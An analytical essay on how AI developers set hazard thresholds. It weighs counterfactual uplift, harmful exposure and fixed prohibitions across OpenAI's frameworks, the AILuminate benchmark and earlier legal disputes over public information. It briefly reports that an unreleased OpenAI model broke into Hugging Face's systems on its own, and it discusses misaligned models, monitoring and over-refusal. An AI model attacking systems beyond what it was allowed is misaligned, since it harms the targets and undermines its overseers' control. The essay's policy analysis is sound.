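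The Critical thresholds for biology and cybersecurity contain no baseline. In biology, a model is Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new kind of threat, or if it can carry out the whole process of making a biological threat without human intervention once connected to laboratory equipment. The missing baseline matters little because, if nobody could do these things before, the success rate without the model is close to zero, and uplift is roughly the success rate with it. For the same reason, an uplift test matters most in the middle range, where people could already do some damage and the developer needs to know how much more they could do with the model.

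Other developers use similar language with different details. OpenAI's threshold is lower in one respect than the "material uplift" threshold quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, because the novice only has to be able to create the threat, not deploy it. OpenAI's term, "meaningful", is as vague as "material". Neither company has said whether a rise from 2% to 3% would be enough, and the wording doesn't settle it.

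The evidence OpenAI collects also doesn't fully match the wording of its biological threshold. Before each covered release, OpenAI runs automated tests that measure "proxies" for the dangerous ability, with performance levels chosen in advance. It tests a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, to approximate what a determined attacker could extract. The biological tests cover five stages of making a weapon and include questions about troubleshooting laboratory work, the kind of calm, technical help that an exposure test misses. But good answers alone don't establish uplift. OpenAI may add slower studies, including laboratory experiments, and an internal group then judges all the evidence. Its judgement can be sound, but nobody has measured the uplift unless one of those studies included people working without the model.

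The framework applies the same reasoning to competitors. If another company released a model with High or Critical abilities and weaker safeguards, attackers could use that one instead, so their success rate without OpenAI's model would rise and the uplift from OpenAI's model would fall. Under the heading "Marginal risk", OpenAI reserves the right to relax its own safeguards in that situation if it rigorously confirms the facts, judges that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announces the change publicly and stays more protective than the other developer. A developer that considered only uplift could drop its safeguards entirely once an equally capable unguarded model was available. OpenAI rules this out to "avoid a race to the bottom on safety", a concern the formula doesn't include.

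### What the criteria removed

The criteria also took two subjects off OpenAI's main list, including persuasion. The first version of the framework had a persuasion category, whose Critical level covered content persuasive enough "to convince almost anyone to take action on a belief" of a certain kind. The second version drops the category. OpenAI argues that many problems of AI persuasion need society-wide solutions, and that the risks don't fit its definition of severe harm. It now handles them through written rules for its models' behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse such as covert influence operations.

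The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this argument "entirely unpersuasive". He grants that many aspects of persuasion call for a response from society, but denies that this gets OpenAI "off the hook". His objection is strong for the old Critical level, because a system that could talk almost anyone into almost anything would surely be capable of severe harm, even on OpenAI's demanding definition. It is weaker for ordinary slanted political posts. OpenAI's stated reason for removing persuasion was severity. It did not claim that its models add nothing to what human propagandists can do, so the removal is not an example of the uplift test being used to show that a danger is small.

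OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological risk from the main list to a set of "Research Categories", which it studies without yet applying the full process. Uplift played a larger part in this decision. Basic information about nuclear weapon design is public, but OpenAI points out that building a working weapon takes extensive, classified expertise, as well as fissile material and specialised equipment. Someone without the material won't succeed, however good the advice is. Measurement was also a problem, because nobody can fully study the subject outside a classified setting.

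Moving the category changed how OpenAI assesses new models and prepares safeguards for them. The company still trains its models to refuse high-risk questions about building weapons and tests whether they do, so a user who asked for help with a bomb in May 2025 should have met the same refusal as in March. Critics of the uplift test sometimes treat a decision to stop tracking a danger as permission to assist with it, which it was not in this case.

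### The rewrite announced in August 2026

OpenAI stated in the 2025 text of the framework that it expected to revise it before any of its models reached Critical. But on 7 August 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Another unreleased OpenAI model had meanwhile broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

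On 18 August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. OpenAI's own post, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), says more cautiously that the company "will evolve" the framework to cover both training and deployment. The post describes tighter isolation of research computers, more monitoring and stronger evidence of good behaviour during training. It announces no change to the five criteria or the wording of the thresholds.

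The Preparedness Framework's criteria of April 2025 still seem to be in force, since no rewritten version appears to have come out by 18 November 2026. OpenAI designated Astra as Critical under the existing framework on 1 September. In OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, the company was still "working on a framework" to codify its new practices. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes safety reviews at the research, internal and external stages of a model's life. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May, explains how the company complies with Californian and European law and leaves the Preparedness Framework in place.

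The Hugging Face breach also shows a limit of the uplift test. The test compares what a person can do with and without a model, so it doesn't apply when a model attacks somebody on its own during an evaluation. In 2025, OpenAI's framework already had separate safeguards against malicious users and against misaligned models, meaning models that cause harm of their own accord. Hazard categories for requests and answers concern the danger from malicious users.

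### Why the test appeals

Safeguards take a lot of resources, and the uplift test directs those resources to where they change what happens. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring of training and internal use takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. A company that devoted as much to every category of unpleasant text would have less left for the few categories in which an answer might help to kill thousands of people. Reviewers' time is limited too, and arguing over a villain's monologue leaves less of it for assessing whether a model can fix a failed experiment.

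The test also keeps harmless knowledge available. Suppose 10,000 people ask a chatbot about the history of chemical warfare, and one of them hopes to hurt somebody. If the answer does not improve that person's chances of doing so, refusing prevents no harm and leaves 9,999 students, novelists and worried citizens without an answer. This is true however terrible chemical weapons are, because the expected harm an answer adds is the severity of an attack multiplied by the increase in its probability, which here is zero.

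Now suppose the question is about a failing step in a dangerous procedure, and an answer would raise the one malicious person's chance of success by one percentage point. If success would kill 1,000 people, answering would add ten expected deaths. That is a strong reason to refuse, even though almost everyone who asks is innocent and the question contains no offensive word. For requests like this one, the uplift test is considerably stricter than a test based on tone, although people sometimes describe it as the lenient option.

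Cautious rules shut out some people who are doing useful work. Kapoor and colleagues mention researchers who wanted to simulate how people behave online, including their toxic speech, and chose a model without safety filters because most closed models would have suppressed the output. Security engineers have a similar problem because they need to find flaws to repair them. For a dual-use subject like security, developers who use the uplift test at least make the right comparison, between how much the model helps attackers beyond the tools they already have and how much it helps the people defending the same systems.

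The formula also suggests alternatives to refusing. A developer can reduce the number of malicious attempts by giving the most capable version only to people it has reason to trust, which OpenAI lists among its possible safeguards as "trust-based access". It can monitor use and cut off attackers before they do much damage. It can also support outside measures that make each successful attempt less harmful, as OpenAI proposes to do by contributing to pandemic preparedness. A reviewer who asks only whether a text is acceptable can only show it or withhold it.

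Judging answers by what they add also lets evidence settle some disagreements. If two biologists disagree about whether a model helps novices, they can at least agree on an experiment that would prove one of them wrong. Two annotators who disagree about whether a joke is demeaning have no such experiment, and they may never agree.

The case has two weaknesses, both of which Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge. The marginal-risk framework can't account for dangers nobody has thought of, and it offers no way to weigh marginal risk against marginal benefit. A developer therefore has to decide for itself how much an open answer is worth. The example of the 10,000 users relied on an unstated judgment of this kind, that their curiosity was worth satisfying.

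The larger weakness is that a developer puts safeguards where it believes the uplift is, and it may be wrong. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do. That mistake concerned a model acting on its own, but a developer could just as easily underestimate how much a model helps its users. It would then leave off safeguards that its own test, correctly applied, would have required.

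## The case for fixed prohibitions and mixed rules

Because a developer can misjudge uplift, some people favor fixed prohibitions in the gravest domains, such as biological and nuclear weapons, so that a model refuses to help no matter how little its help would add. Others would keep both tests and apply each to the harms it describes best. The AILuminate benchmark and OpenAI's model rules both mix the tests, mostly without specifying which test each rule is based on.

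### Refusing whatever the answer adds

Fixed prohibitions often concern information hazards, which are dangers that come from the spread of true information. Accuracy is normally desirable in a chatbot, but it makes answers about these topics more dangerous. A false recipe for a weapon, for example, may hurt only the person who tries it.

OpenAI sets out prohibitions like these in its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. In the version dated 27 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) wrote that its models "should never be used to facilitate critical and high severity harms", such as terrorism, child abuse and the creation of biological or nuclear weapons. The strictest rules in the Spec have "root" authority, so neither users nor the companies that build products on the model can override them. When two root rules conflict, the model should "default to inaction".

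*On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a commentary on an earlier version of the Spec, asks OpenAI to say plainly when it intends an objective to act as a veto. A fixed prohibition is a veto because once a request falls under it, the benefits of answering no longer count.

One argument for such a veto is that measurements of uplift come late. A developer needs a working model before it can test what people do with it, and the model may be on sale by the time the results are in. On related grounds, thezvi rejects the whole list of five criteria in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which includes "net new". He argues that a policy to "only defend against moves I can lay out in detail" is doomed, and that developers should evaluate risks "long before they become problems".

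Thezvi's best example, OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement, shows how a threshold can depend on evidence that arrives too late to act on. One sign of that level is several months of model development at five times the 2024 pace. By his arithmetic, OpenAI would have built at least three more generations of models before it could confirm the sign, and probably four, because each would speed up work on the next. He acknowledges that this sign is only a backstop to another test for the same level.

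This argument supports early safeguards more than it supports refusing particular requests. thezvi is concerned with which dangers a company should watch, and he accepts OpenAI's decision to give nuclear and radiological weapons less attention. A fixed prohibition also cannot deal with what he calls "unknown unknowns", because somebody has to name a subject before a model can refuse to help with it.

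The harm a mistake could do is a stronger argument for fixed prohibitions. Suppose that answering a whole class of questions for a year would bring benefits worth *B*, but there is a probability *q* that the developer has misjudged the uplift and the answers lead to a disaster with harm *D*. Refusing is better if *q* × *D* is greater than *B*, or if *q* is greater than *B*/*D*. If the harm would be 10,000 times as large as the benefits, the developer should refuse whenever *q* is above 0.01%. No way of measuring uplift is accurate enough to rule out an error that rare. For a class of rude jokes, where the harm from the worst outcome might be only twice as large as the benefits, *q* would have to exceed 50% to justify refusing.

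Refusing too much is also easier to correct than disclosing too much. A developer can change an overly strict rule next week, and the people it turned away will have lost some time, but it cannot take back a working method that users have already copied.

The same arithmetic, used carelessly, would justify refusing almost anything, because somebody can imagine a route to catastrophe from a microbiology course, and a large enough *D* outweighs any benefit. *B* isn't always small either, since vaccine researchers need some of the same knowledge as people who would misuse it. The argument is convincing only where a developer can describe a believable route from the answers to the disaster, a requirement close to the first of the criteria thezvi rejects.

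Uncertainty also supports refusing only until good evidence arrives, which is a weaker position than refusing whatever the evidence shows. A developer that ran an excellent trial and found no uplift would have to explain why the ban should stay. It could answer that its next model may provide uplift, or that users can more easily persuade a model to break a ban that has exceptions.

The case for fixed prohibitions is strong because a model that weighs each request separately relies on facts that users can invent and the model usually can't check. The AILuminate test set includes users who try this, for example by claiming to be AI safety researchers. OpenAI allowed no "good cause" exception to its rules on restricted and sensitive content, even for research that seems legitimate. It reasoned similarly about political persuasion. A user might ask for arguments tailored to change their own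 mind, but if the model agreed, anyone could pretend to be the person they wanted to manipulate. Users have no reason to lie about themselves if the rule ignores what they say, but such a rule also turns away researchers who are telling the truth.

### A fixed rule still needs a boundary

Critics reply that applying a fixed prohibition requires deciding how much assistance counts as help. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* states that a model "should never provide detailed instructions for building a bomb", but also that "no idea is inherently off limits for discussion". Whether an answer about bombs is allowed therefore depends on whether it counts as "detailed" instructions. A school chemistry lesson on why some mixtures explode helps a bomb-maker slightly, so a ban on any help would forbid it.

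Suppose a developer instead forbids "serious uplift" towards weapons that could kill thousands of people. To decide whether uplift is serious, a reviewer must compare what someone could do with the answer and without it, which is the comparison the rule was meant to avoid. OpenAI's verb "facilitate" raises the same difficulty, because even a weather forecast could facilitate a chemical attack.

The critics are right about this, but a fixed rule still differs from case-by-case judgement. Its drafters can make the comparison once, with the help of specialists and evidence that no reviewer has while a user waits for a reply. They might decide to allow textbook explanations but prohibit help with a failed attempt. A reviewer then only has to recognise help with a failed attempt, not judge whether this particular user would have solved the problem anyway. The boundary will be wrong for some people,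 such as a specialist who would gain almost nothing from the answer but gets the same refusal as a novice.

A developer can use different rules for different subjects. When a user asks about picking a bicycle lock, the developer could let the response depend on how much it adds to what the user could find elsewhere, because the harm from a mistake is a stolen bicycle. For weapons that could cause mass casualties, the developer could prohibit assistance regardless of how much it adds.

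A badly drawn boundary can also make two root rules conflict. The 2025 Model Spec also gave root authority to an instruction to try to prevent imminent real-world harm. A cleaner might feel ill after two products spill and mix, and ask what gas they produced and how dangerous it is. A useful warning would also give a poisoner some information. If the rule against helping poisoners covered that warning, it would conflict with the instruction to prevent harm, and a model that defaulted to inaction would not answer the cleaner.

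### How AILuminate mixes the tests

Ghosh and colleagues use different rules for different categories in the AILuminate benchmark, instead of applying one test throughout. The verbs in each rule are a good guide to the kind of harm it addresses. The last column of the table is an interpretation, since the rules don't mention counterfactual uplift or harmful exposure.

| Category | An answer may | An answer may not | Test that fits |
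|---|---|---|---|
| Indiscriminate weapons | Describe how people make or use them | Enable, encourage or endorse making them | Both |
| Child sexual exploitation | Contain information about it | Contain, describe, enable, encourage or endorse it | Both, with exposure enough on its own |
| Hate | Demean people for their profession, politics or criminal history | Demean or dehumanise people for sensitive personal characteristics | Exposure |
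| Privacy | Give publicly available information about a person | Give sensitive, non-public details that could undermine someone's security | Mainly uplift |
| Sexual content | Describe sex clinically | Contain pornography or erotic chat | Exposure |
| Specialised advice | Advise, with a disclaimer | Advise without one | Neither |

The most important difference between the weapons rule and the child abuse rule is that the child abuse rule prohibits description. An answer may describe the making of nerve gas, but describing the sexual abuse of a child is a violation whatever the reader does next. This makes sense because a sexual description of a child is objectionable in itself, while a description of a weapon becomes dangerous when somebody can use it.

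The weapons rule is hard to apply because "describe" refers to the form of an answer and "enable" to its effect, and one answer can do both. For example, a sufficiently detailed account of how a government built a weapon also tells readers how to build one. Annotators can't observe the effect, so Ghosh and colleagues tell them to ask whether the answer goes beyond common knowledge.

They accept common knowledge because people can already find it, and they say a chatbot should generally receive "the same graces as a search engine". An answer goes beyond common knowledge if it draws on classified, non-public or obscure information, or if it assembles public facts into a plan of action. The rule about plans applies the uplift test sensibly, because someone with only search results would still have to select, order and reconcile them.

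The permission to share common knowledge ends if the user shows malicious intent. The same generic sentence can therefore be allowed in one conversation and prohibited in another, even if it adds nothing to what either user could do. Uplift alone can't justify that difference, but a company may reasonably refuse to cooperate with someone who has announced a plan to hurt people.

Some material stays off limits even though it is on the internet. Ghosh and colleagues give child abuse material, bomb-making recipes and bank-account numbers as examples of "particularly hazardous information", without stating what they have in common. The reasons for withholding them differ. Another copy of an abuse image harms the child again, and each new person who obtains a bank-account number can attempt fraud. Neither reason applies to a bomb recipe that anyone can find. To justify withholding the recipe,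 a developer has to argue either that it is harder to find and follow than people suppose, or that bombs belong under a fixed prohibition.

The rules allow more freedom in fiction, where a character may urge his accomplice to rob a bank, although the chatbot may not urge the user to do so. Ghosh and colleagues describe this exception in terms of encouragement. Extending it to instructions would be a mistake, because they work just as well when a fictional character recites them. Similarly, the exceptions for hate allow an answer to discuss historically hateful views for educational purposes, because the surrounding explanation changes how the words affect a reader.

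Specialised advice shows that the two tests don't cover everything. A chatbot may give medical, legal, financial or electoral advice if it adds a disclaimer, and annotators ignore whether the advice is correct. The danger is that someone relies on a bad answer, which can harm them even if nobody takes offence or gains a harmful ability.

This mixture is workable for annotators, who don't have to decide which category an answer violates. But the resulting labels are a poor guide to danger, and the benchmark isn't presented as an assessment of the risk of actual harm. The official test has 1,000 prompts for each of the twelve categories, so weapons get as many as defamation. It consists of single questions, which leaves out help that builds up over a long conversation, and none of its simulated users is an expert at getting round safeguards.

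### OpenAI's Model Spec before and after October 2026

The 2025 Model Spec combined all the approaches described so far. OpenAI told its models not to demean protected groups, which follows the exposure test. It also told them to withhold private information "even if the information is available somewhere online", a fixed rule that excludes the availability argument. AILuminate's privacy rule is looser because it covers only non-public information. If somebody leaks a company's payroll, OpenAI's rule clearly covers the employees' social security numbers, but an AILuminate annotator has to decide whether they still count as non-public.

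One rule in the 2025 text explicitly applied the uplift test. It allowed a model to translate, summarise, reformat or correct the grammar of text a user had supplied, even if the model would have refused to write that text itself. OpenAI reasoned that the "incremental risk" is minimal because the user already has the content and many simpler tools can do the same. For example, a model could extract names and phone numbers from an alumni directory that a user uploaded, but it would refuse to look up a mayor's personal number. The exception did not allow the model to add anything dangerous, whether by filling in missing parts, correcting instructions for a harmful act or fetching forbidden text from a link.

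This is a careful use of the uplift test, but it pays little attention to exposure. Suppose the exception applies to a violent group's recruitment leaflet. Translating it gives the owner little new ability, because translation software is free. But the translation may reach and harm people who couldn't read the original. OpenAI said that because the model often lacks the context to judge, it might deal with misuse of the exception in other ways, such as monitoring unusual activity.

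OpenAI updated the Spec on 18 August 2026, mainly to clarify how models should relate to teenagers, handle false premises and describe their own limits, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026). A larger revision followed on 29 October. OpenAI explained in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models now take more consequential actions and need judgement for situations that their instructions don't address. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports OpenAI as saying that the underlying principles were already in the document and that the new arrangement explains the reasons for them.

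thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found them philosophically and practically similar. The table below sets the 2025 version beside the revision as he describes it.

| | October 2025 | 29 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Organising ideas | Helpfulness and freedom for users; minimising harm; sensible defaults | Faithfulness to human intent; harm minimisation; honesty and transparency; human agency; care |
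| Red lines | Never facilitate critical and high-severity harms, along with other commitments | Unchanged |
| Stated purpose of root rules | Avoid catastrophic risks, direct physical harm, breaches of law and damage to the chain of command | Less emphasis on physical harm and the chain of command, more on private information and breaches of law |
| Sources of risk | Misaligned goals; execution errors; harmful instructions | Manipulation by third parties; failures originating with the model; harmful instructions from users or developers |

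The definition of minimising harm is the most relevant part of the revision for hazard categories. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises it as respecting firm safety boundaries and accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions. Firm boundaries are fixed prohibitions. Foreseeable consequences could include uplift, since the consequences of an answer are what would not have happened without it. But a developer can also foresee that an insult will hurt its reader, so the phrase covers exposure too and doesn't commit OpenAI to either test.

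thezvi dislikes the new description of root rules, though he notes that most of the key elements remain. The change in emphasis could matter if it influences how OpenAI writes future prohibitions, because private information and illegality are different concerns from physical injury. It doesn't by itself mean that a model will answer more questions about weapons, since the red lines are the same as before.

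His criticism of the examples is more serious. He finds that many of the new ones have overdetermined answers and don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. If every consideration in an example favours refusal, the model can't learn from it which consideration matters. Any rule that relies on words like "detailed" or "facilitate" needs examples close to the boundary.

The revision also prompted comparisons with the constitution that Anthropic, a competitor, wrote for its Claude models. CNA thought OpenAI's use of written values echoed Anthropic's approach. thezvi thought the contrast had, if anything, widened, because the Model Spec still consists of rules of action while the constitution emphasises character and virtue. This matters for uplift because a model that relies on its own judgement can assess how much a particular answer adds, while a model that follows a rule depends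 on the rule's writers having done so.

In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI defends its preference for a chain of command. It argues against training models to choose which instructions to obey according to its own view of what is good for society, because that would put it in the position of "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". This is a reasonable worry about politics and private choices, where people disagree deeply. It is less relevant to nerve gas, where people mostly disagree about what helps an attacker.

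### Categories that need both tests

A developer that used only one test would miss part of the danger in some subjects, such as self-harm. A guide to suicide methods does harm through both uplift and exposure, but the two can also occur separately. A reply may approve of an attempt without mentioning methods, or it may provide a method in a kind and neutral tone.

Ghosh and colleagues include disordered eating in this category, where the two harms are especially hard to separate. A very strict diet plan gives most readers nothing they couldn't find in a magazine, but for someone with an eating disorder it can be both a method and an encouragement. The category excludes dangerous things that people do for other reasons, so an answer can encourage extreme sports or even smoking without violating it. A reviewer therefore has to judge whether the person wants to be harmed, and may have to guess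 from very little evidence.

Extremist manuals combine propaganda with practical instructions. The 2025 Model Spec prohibited content that "praises, endorses, or aids" violent extremist agendas, and its examples show how much depends on context. The spec allowed a model to explain what ISIS is and how recruitment pamphlets work, but not to write a pamphlet, even with a disclaimer. The model could quote a dehumanising line of propaganda if it marked the line as propaganda and explained the harm. A neutral outline of the stages recruits go through might be useful to a teacher, but it counted as a violation if the user had said they were thinking of joining ISIS.

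Critical framing can make propaganda acceptable because it changes how readers take the words, but it doesn't make instructions safer. If a manual opens by condemning violence and then explains how to carry out an attack, readers can still use it to carry one out.

The two harms also multiply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten readers of a manual would have attempted an attack anyway, each with a 10% chance of success, so that one attack succeeds on average. If the manual's rhetoric persuades ten more people to try, the average rises to two. If its instructions instead double the original ten readers' chances, the average also rises to two. If the manual does both, there are 20 attempts with a 20% chance each, and four succeed on average. That is three more than without the manual, whereas the rhetoric or the instructions alone would add only one. Reviewers who score the two parts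 separately and add the scores will underestimate the danger of the whole manual.

OpenAI addressed both uplift and harmful exposure in a single rule on 30 October 2026, when it announced limits on what ChatGPT will say about past mass attacks. Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms* reports that the limits cover details of the weapons used and how attackers obtained them, which could help an imitator. They also cover detailed comparisons of the scale of harm that could "amplify an attacker's notoriety". A ranking of attacks by death toll doesn't help anyone carry one out, but it may appeal to someone who wants that notoriety. The limits apply to all users, so they may also affect historians and people who study how to prevent such attacks.

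For teenagers, OpenAI went further and adopted something close to a fixed prohibition. According to CNA's *OpenAI to limit weapons information for teens on ChatGPT in violence-prevention push*, the company will restrict practical information on weapons and security systems that could be misused, even when a teenager shows no sign of violent intent. The restriction relies on estimates of users' ages, so it will probably affect some adults by mistake. As with any fixed rule, OpenAI must also decide where to draw the boundary. ChatGPT may refuse to tell a fifteen-year-old how a burglar alarm works, and the teenager may then find the answer with a search engine.

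## Does public availability make an answer harmless?

A fifteen-year-old who can look up burglar alarms with a search engine seems to gain nothing when ChatGPT explains them. People argue the same way about far more dangerous subjects. Set out in steps, the availability argument is:

1. The information in the answer is already public.
2. Anyone who would get it from the model could get it elsewhere.
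3. So the answer adds nothing to what anyone can do.

The conclusion concerns only uplift, so it is no defence of slurs or abuse images.

The first premise is usually easy to check, and it is often true because developers train models largely on public text. It is false for some answers, such as a diagnosis of a user's failed attempt, which depends on details nobody has published.

The argument depends mostly on the second premise, especially the word "could". Someone who could find the information elsewhere might need months to do it, choose a version that doesn't work, or give up. The conclusion follows only if the people who would have asked the model succeed just as often without it. Even then, the answer is harmless only if its convenience doesn't lead more people to try.

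### What public information costs to use

Public information can still be hard to find, and small obstacles add up. As an invented example, suppose a search has five stages and 80% of the people who reach each stage complete it. Only about 33% finish the search (0.8⁵). If a model gave the same information in one reply, about three times as many people would get it, even though every page was already public.

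Choosing among published options can take far longer than finding them. If a procedure involves ten decisions and published sources give two options for each, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations. Suppose only one works, and a novice can't tell good options from bad ones or tell from a failure which decision was wrong. The novice's first attempt then has a 1 in 1,024 chance of success, or about 0.1%. If each attempt takes a week and the novice never repeats a combination, success takes about 512 attempts on average, or almost ten years. A source that identifies the right option for all ten decisions would cut this to a week, even if all the information it gives is already published.

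The source doesn't have to be perfect. If it is right 90% of the time on each decision, independently of the others, it gets all ten right about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). That is still more than 300 times the novice's unaided chance.

The result depends heavily on these assumptions. A specialist who knows eight of the ten answers has only four combinations left and could try them all in a month. A novice who can test each decision separately will fail at most ten times, because a failed option identifies the other as correct. The gain is largest for a beginner facing a long procedure whose mistakes show up only at the end. AILuminate's annotators can reach a similar verdict without this calculation, since their rules treat a plan assembled from public facts as going beyond common knowledge.

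Published instructions can also be wrong, and correcting them takes skill. The US Department of Justice (1997), in a report to Congress on bomb-making information, quoted a member of an online discussion group who had followed a recipe posted there and "nearly blew my arms off". Another member replied that it was his own fault and told him to "quit sniveling". The group evidently didn't help him work out what had gone wrong.

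A would-be attacker also risks being noticed while searching. Alexe (2026), in *From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface*, explains that intelligence services have traditionally watched for signs such as unusual purchases and suspicious laboratory activity. Someone who does the early research in an encrypted app, or with an open model on their own computer, may leave fewer traces. The risk of detection doesn't always support the critics of the availability argument, because people can also read a library book in private, and a company that hosts a chatbot can monitor conversations in a way that a publisher can't monitor readers. The worry about undetected research is greatest for models that people run themselves.

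### Where the argument is strongest

Defenders of the argument can accept all of this and reply that a single search is enough to find many answers. A person who wants the date of a gas attack has nothing to select, combine or correct. Even for bomb-making information, a cursory search of the Library of Congress by Justice Department investigators turned up at least 50 publications largely devoted to the subject, and one website listed more than 110 texts. When a single public source is complete, correct and easy to recognise as correct, the second premise is close to true.

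Refusals also burden people with ordinary reasons to ask. Some of the publications on the department's list were manuals for road builders, miners and farmers. A refusal may well hinder such readers most, because someone set on an attack has a strong motive to keep looking, while a student with an essay due tomorrow may just drop the topic. Security engineers also lose time when a model won't explain a published flaw that attackers can read about too.

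That argument assumes attackers are persistent, and some aren't. The Justice Department described a suspect in Kansas who admitted building his devices from a *Reader's Digest* account of a murder. He apparently used what was readily available. Refusals could stop people like him even if they hardly delay a determined group.

Another reply is that attackers have mainly lacked practical skill and materials, not information. The department counted about 117 threats since 1970 to detonate a nuclear device, roughly half of which included sketches or phrases taken from public sources, but it knew of no working nuclear device built from published information. Alexe cites an assessment that found more than 40 plots and incidents involving the poison ricin since the late 1970s, none of which caused mass casualties, generally because the people involved produced crude material.

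This is good evidence that reading instructions doesn't make someone able to follow them, but it doesn't show that public availability makes an answer harmless. If lack of skill stops an attacker, information adds little whether it is public or secret. The reply also gets weaker as models get better at diagnosing failed attempts, because diagnosis is part of the skill the attacker lacks.

Developers used several of these replies after the *New York Times* reported on biosecurity experts' tests of chatbots. According to Alexe's August 2026 account, the experts shared transcripts in which leading chatbots gave strikingly detailed suggestions for obtaining, assembling and spreading pathogens. The developers responded that many of the tests had used older models, that newer models would refuse some of the most serious prompts, and that the examples did not "meaningfully increase" an untrained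 person's ability to cause harm. Experts quoted in the same coverage agreed that chatbots alone don't make complex biological weapons easy to produce.

The replies are hard to reconcile, because if the old answers added nothing, it isn't obvious why newer models should refuse to give them. A company may reasonably refuse as a precaution, but it is then allowing that the availability argument may be wrong. The claim about untrained people also leaves out the users who worry some analysts most, those with some relevant background. These analysts think chatbots can help such people combine open sources, check whether a plan is feasible and put its steps in order.

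Alexe ran a small test of the same kind by posing as a crime writer and asking a chatbot about ways to spread a virus. The answers were broadly consistent with published science and fell short of a usable protocol, but Alexe judged them accurate enough to be meaningful to someone with training and a laboratory. Because this was one author's judgement of one conversation, without a comparison group, it can't establish how much the chatbot added to what the same reader could have found in a textbook.

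### Earlier disputes over public information

Courts dealt with dangerous public information long before chatbots. In March 1979, in *United States v. Progressive*, federal judge Robert Warren of Wisconsin stopped a magazine from publishing Howard Morland's article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no security clearance and said he had worked out the design from public sources and interviews. The government replied that the article was dangerous because it presented together concepts that nobody had previously disclosed together. The 1,024 combinations illustrate the same point. Warren found that some of the concepts were not public. He accepted that nobody could build a hydrogen bomb in a basement, but he thought the article might help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends.

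No higher court decided who was right. In September 1979, while the appeal was pending, a Madison newspaper printed a letter by Charles Hansen containing much of the same information. The letter made the injunction pointless, whether or not the government's argument about combining facts was sound. The government dropped the case, and the magazine published the article that November. By 1997, the Justice Department listed two of Hansen's books among the readily available works on nuclear weapons.

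After the Oklahoma City bombing of April 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein proposed to outlaw distributing bomb-making information for criminal purposes. The Senate agreed, but House and Senate negotiators replaced her proposal with a study, which became the department's 1997 report. The department concluded that anyone interested "can easily obtain detailed instructions from readily accessible sources", and that such instructions played a part in real crimes. Between 1985 and June 1996, investigators of at least 30 bombings and four attempted bombings recovered instructions that the suspects had obtained from the internet.

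These two findings are hard to reconcile with the idea that public information is harmless. But they don't establish how many bombings would have failed without the instructions, and the department admitted it had no data on this. An FBI survey found that bombing incidents rose almost fourfold between 1984 and 1994, but it did not examine whether published instructions had contributed. Possession of a manual was often only circumstantial evidence that the bomber had used it.

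The department's solution was to make liability depend on the state of mind of whoever passes on the information. Congress eventually agreed, though the Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* describes the law's passage as stretching over three Congresses. The law prohibits teaching people to make explosives or weapons of mass destruction, or distributing information on how to do so, if the person sharing the information intends it to be used in a federal crime of violence or knows that a recipient plans to use it for one. Sending an encyclopaedia page to someone known to be planning a bombing can therefore be a crime, even if publishing the page was lawful and the recipient could have found it in a library.

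Like the platforms' intent conditions, that rule is hard to apply to chatbots. But it suggests that lawmakers saw a difference between making information publicly available and giving it to a particular person who needs it.

In the 2011–12 debate over H5N1 bird flu, the information was not yet public. Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin had each made forms of the virus that could pass between ferrets through the air. In December 2011, a US advisory board on biosecurity recommended that their papers omit the details others would need to repeat the work. Critics replied that public health officials needed those details to watch for dangerous mutations. After seeing revised manuscripts and further evidence, the board changed its mind in March 2012, and both papers appeared in full that year.

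The availability argument couldn't justify the original publication, because there was no other source. Once the papers were out, anyone who repeated their contents could use the argument. A developer that uses it relies on decisions others made, perhaps for reasons unrelated to AI. The journals knew that mostly scientists would read the papers, but a chatbot that explains them step by step serves a different audience.

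The Dutch government also applied export controls, which restrict sending sensitive technology abroad, to Fouchier's paper. It required him to obtain a licence before he sent the manuscript to an American journal. European rules exempt basic scientific research and information in the public domain, but the public-domain exemption couldn't help him because the paper would become public only after he had sent it. He obtained a licence in April 2012 and challenged the requirement. A Dutch court upheld it in 2013, and an appeal court set that ruling aside in 2015 without deciding whether he had needed a licence.

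American export rules also generally exempt published, unclassified technology. Since 2020, however, certain computer files for making a gun's frame or receiver can remain controlled even after someone posts them online, if they are ready to load into a 3D printer or an automated machine tool. The drafters evidently saw that such a file removes the need for skill as well as for information. A chatbot that guides a novice through every decision is more like that file than like a textbook, because it also reduces the skill the novice needs.

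### How AI laws adopt the argument

American states have nonetheless written the availability argument into their laws on advanced AI. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce "catastrophic risk". The term covers a model's contribution to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident, for example by giving expert-level assistance with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

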